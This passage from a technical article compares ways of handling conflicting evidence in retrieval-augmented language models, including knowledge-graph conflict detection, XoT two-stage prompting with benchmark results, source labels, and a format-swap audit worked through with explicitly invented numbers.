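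He and colleagues look for conflicts earlier, while building the knowledge graph. They group facts that share a subject, a subject and relation, or a subject and object. A language model then confirms which groups contain real contradictions, and another step uses the supporting chunks to merge, revise or remove facts. This saves work when answering questions, but rejected claims are removed before any user asks about them. If the model that decides favors prose over tables, the graph may keep claims from prose and lose conflicting claims from tables.

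Detecting conflicts also takes enough context to avoid false alarms. The best retriever that Tian and colleagues tested found the right group of near-identical tables for 67.0% of questions but the right table for only 18.2%. If a retriever returns last year's table alongside this year's, the two will appear to disagree. *DataRecycle* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two figures for Tesla's annual sales in Germany, 200,000 and 250,000, which are compatible if they refer to different years. Their system stores each value with its entity, attribute, time, scope and unit, so that it can compare values that refer to the same thing. Plain triples would need extra fields for the time, scope and unit.

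A system that finds a conflict still has to get the model to mention it, and a general request for balance may not be enough. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of an answer's claims that some retrieved documents support and others contradict. On 100 contentious questions, this share averaged 51.3% for GPT-5.4-Mini with an ordinary prompt and 50.2% with the prompt that stressed balance most. For Qwen3-32B, it rose from 53.9% to 55.8%.

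A more specific instruction that names the two claims and requires both in the answer might work better. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, removing the notes about conflicts lowered correctness by only 1.3 points, while the transparency rating fell from 4.35 to 1.42 on a five-point scale. Reporting conflicts therefore needn't reduce accuracy, but it makes answers longer, and reporting a conflict where none exists would cast doubt on correct information.

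### XoT: list the candidates, then choose

Zhao and colleagues propose a different way to handle a conflict that has already reached the prompt. Their method, XoT, short for explanation-based thinking, splits the task into two stages. For Brekke, they would work like this:

```
Stage 1: list the candidates
  Given:  the question, the triples and the passages
  Task:   list every plausible answer that the evidence supports
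          do not judge the answers or drop any because they conflict
          explain each one briefly, without naming its source
  Result: Bergen, with an explanation
          Stavanger, with an explanation

Stage 2: choose
  Given:  the candidates and their explanations
  Task:   consider how the explanations conflict
          give the most appropriate final answer or answers
```

The idea is to keep the model from settling on one type of evidence too early. Leaving out the sources should also hide their original format in the second stage. In the published example about Richard Nixon's place of death, the format was still visible because GPT-4o's explanations began with "The structured triple indicates" and "The unstructured text mentions".

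The next table compares XoT with the direct prompt on ConflictQA's 802 single-source questions. The middle columns give exact match, and the last column gives the estimated format preference ratio (FPR) for triples over passages, calculated as it was for the direct answers earlier.

| Model | False triples: direct → XoT | False passages: direct → XoT | Average change, in points | FPR, triples over passages |
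|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 7.6% → 13.3% | 52.4% → 21.6% | −12.6 | 0.86 → 0.59 |
| Open-Mistral-7B | 13.5% → 9.4% | 47.1% → 18.5% | −16.4 | 0.75 → 0.59 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.4% → 39.8% | 43.8% → 40.4% | 0.0 | 0.56 → 0.52 |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% → 43.1% | 46.6% → 41.9% | +2.9 | 0.62 → 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 33.2% → 36.5% | 40.2% → 36.5% | −0.2 | 0.56 → 0.50 |
| o3-mini | 38.0% → 39.8% | 52.6% → 38.8% | −6.0 | 0.60 → 0.50 |

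GPT-4o gained 10.47 points when the triples were false and lost 4.67 when the passages were false. Qwen3-8B gained 5.73 and lost 30.87 in the same two cases. If the two kinds of error were equally common, only GPT-4o would benefit overall.

On these questions, XoT moved trust from the triples toward the passages, whereas better judgment should have raised accuracy whichever source was false. With XoT, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and o3-mini trusted the two formats almost equally on average, but they were hardly better at finding the right answer. An estimated 60% of GPT-4o's one-sided answers were right with the direct prompt and 62% with XoT. For o3-mini, the share fell from 57% to 54%.

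Misplaced trust in prose explains only part of Qwen3-8B's large loss. Exact match counts answers that list both claims as failures, and by the same estimate, the share of such answers when the passages were false rose from 36% to 51%. A user might prefer an answer like that to a confident wrong one, but the share of answers that were entirely wrong also rose, from 12% to 28%.

The results are better on the 430 questions that require both sources. GPT-4o gained 9.07 points with false triples and 2.09 with false passages, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking gained 5.58 and 4.42. A shift toward prose can't explain gains in both conditions, so separating the candidates may help these models on harder questions. Qwen3-8B still lost 23.26 points when the passages were false.

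XoT needs no training or access to model internals, though the extra stage adds cost and delay. A team that knows its knowledge graph is more reliable than its documents should be careful with XoT, because it could weaken a useful preference for the graph.

### Source labels and the case for trusting a format

That raises the question of whether a preference for one format is always a fault. People often enter data into a curated database under rules that web pages don't follow. Suppose 95% of a database's entries and 85% of the statements on web pages are correct, with independent errors. When the two disagree and one of them is right, the database is right 77% of the time:

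```
database right, page wrong = 0.95 × 0.15 = 0.1425
database wrong, page right = 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.0425

0.1425 / (0.1425 + 0.0425) = 0.77
```

If a model can tell from the layout which of two conflicting claims came from the database, and knows nothing else about them, it can reasonably accept the database's claim, even though it would then fail the indifference test.

Layout is a weak guide to the source. An infobox and a paragraph can come from the same Wikipedia page, and in a system like the one He and colleagues describe, a language model extracts the triples from documents. Anyone can also publish a false claim as a table. Models' measured preferences don't match reliability very well either, since small models favored prose over tables even when language models had written both.

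A label such as "staff database, checked in 2024" states the source and date directly. Unlike layout, it can distinguish a careful database from a careless one, and it survives conversion to another format. The operator should write the label from the system's own records, since any document can include a claim to be authoritative. The date should be the one the fact applies to, because a download date can mislead a model if it matches the date in the question.

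Labels help only if the model uses them, and some recent models give almost no weight to a source's track record. A system can instead rank the sources itself. Wang and colleagues had a language model score each document on five criteria, with authority and recency weighted most heavily. The choice based on these scores matched human judgments in 82.7% of 200 factual conflicts, compared with 78.3% when the language model chose directly and 53.4% for a random choice.

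No study seems to have tested source labels against layout in the same prompts. But if a prompt identifies both sources, there is little reason for the answer to change when the same claim moves from a sentence to a table. Using layout as a clue is defensible mainly when the system has not recorded where its evidence came from, and recording the sources would be better.

### A format-swap audit

Format effects vary with the model and the data, so published results are a poor substitute for measuring those effects in a team's own system. Kim and colleagues recommend testing formats on the deployed model, with data that resemble the intended use.

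The audit starts with a fixed set of conflicts, for example 200 questions from the logs for which the system retrieved incompatible claims. If there aren't enough, the team can create more by changing values in copies of real records. For each question, the team writes both claims in two formats, keeping the facts and source labels the same. It then makes the four counterbalanced prompts by swapping the claims between formats and between positions. Everything else stays as in the live system, including the instructions and the model's settings.

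The team compares answers across each format swap while keeping the order of the claims the same. This gives two comparisons per question, or 400 in total. Invented results might look like this:

| Answers before and after the swap | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| The same claim both times | 248 |
| The claim in prose both times | 72 |
| The claim in the table both times | 20 |
| Both claims reported both times | 36 |
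| One claim in one answer, both in the other | 24 |

The format swap changed the answer in 72 + 20 + 24 = 116 comparisons, or 29%. Some answers would change even without a swap, because models don't always give the same answer to the same prompt. The team should therefore also run each prompt twice unchanged. If 32 of the 800 repeated answers differed from the first ones, the background rate would be 4%, and format would account for roughly 25 of the 29 percentage points.

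An average preference would make the problem look smaller. Suppose that, in the 24 comparisons in the last row, the one-sided answer followed the prose 15 times and the table 9 times:

```
answers for prose = 248 + 2 × 72 + 15 = 407
answers for table = 248 + 2 × 20 + 9  = 297

FPR, prose over table = 407 / (407 + 297) = 0.58
DCR                   = (2 × 36 + 24) / 800 = 12%
```

The answer depended on the layout for 29% of the questions, even though an FPR of 0.58 looks mild. With 200 independent questions, the margin of error is about six points either way. The team should also check how many of the changed answers went from right to wrong, since those do the most damage.

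This version puts both claims directly into the prompt, so it can't detect problems in retrieval. A second version puts the claims in the document store in their two formats and runs the whole system. If the biography reaches the prompt in 180 of 200 cases as prose but in only 140 as a table, the parser, the chunking or the retriever is treating the formats differently, and changing the answer prompt won't fix that.

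To test a remedy, the team reruns the same questions and checks accuracy as well as changed answers. Both matter because XoT can remove a preference without making a model more accurate. If the remedy is to convert all evidence to a common format, the team should swap the formats before conversion, so that the audit also detects any information lost in conversion. The team should repeat the audit whenever it changes the model, the parser or the retriever.
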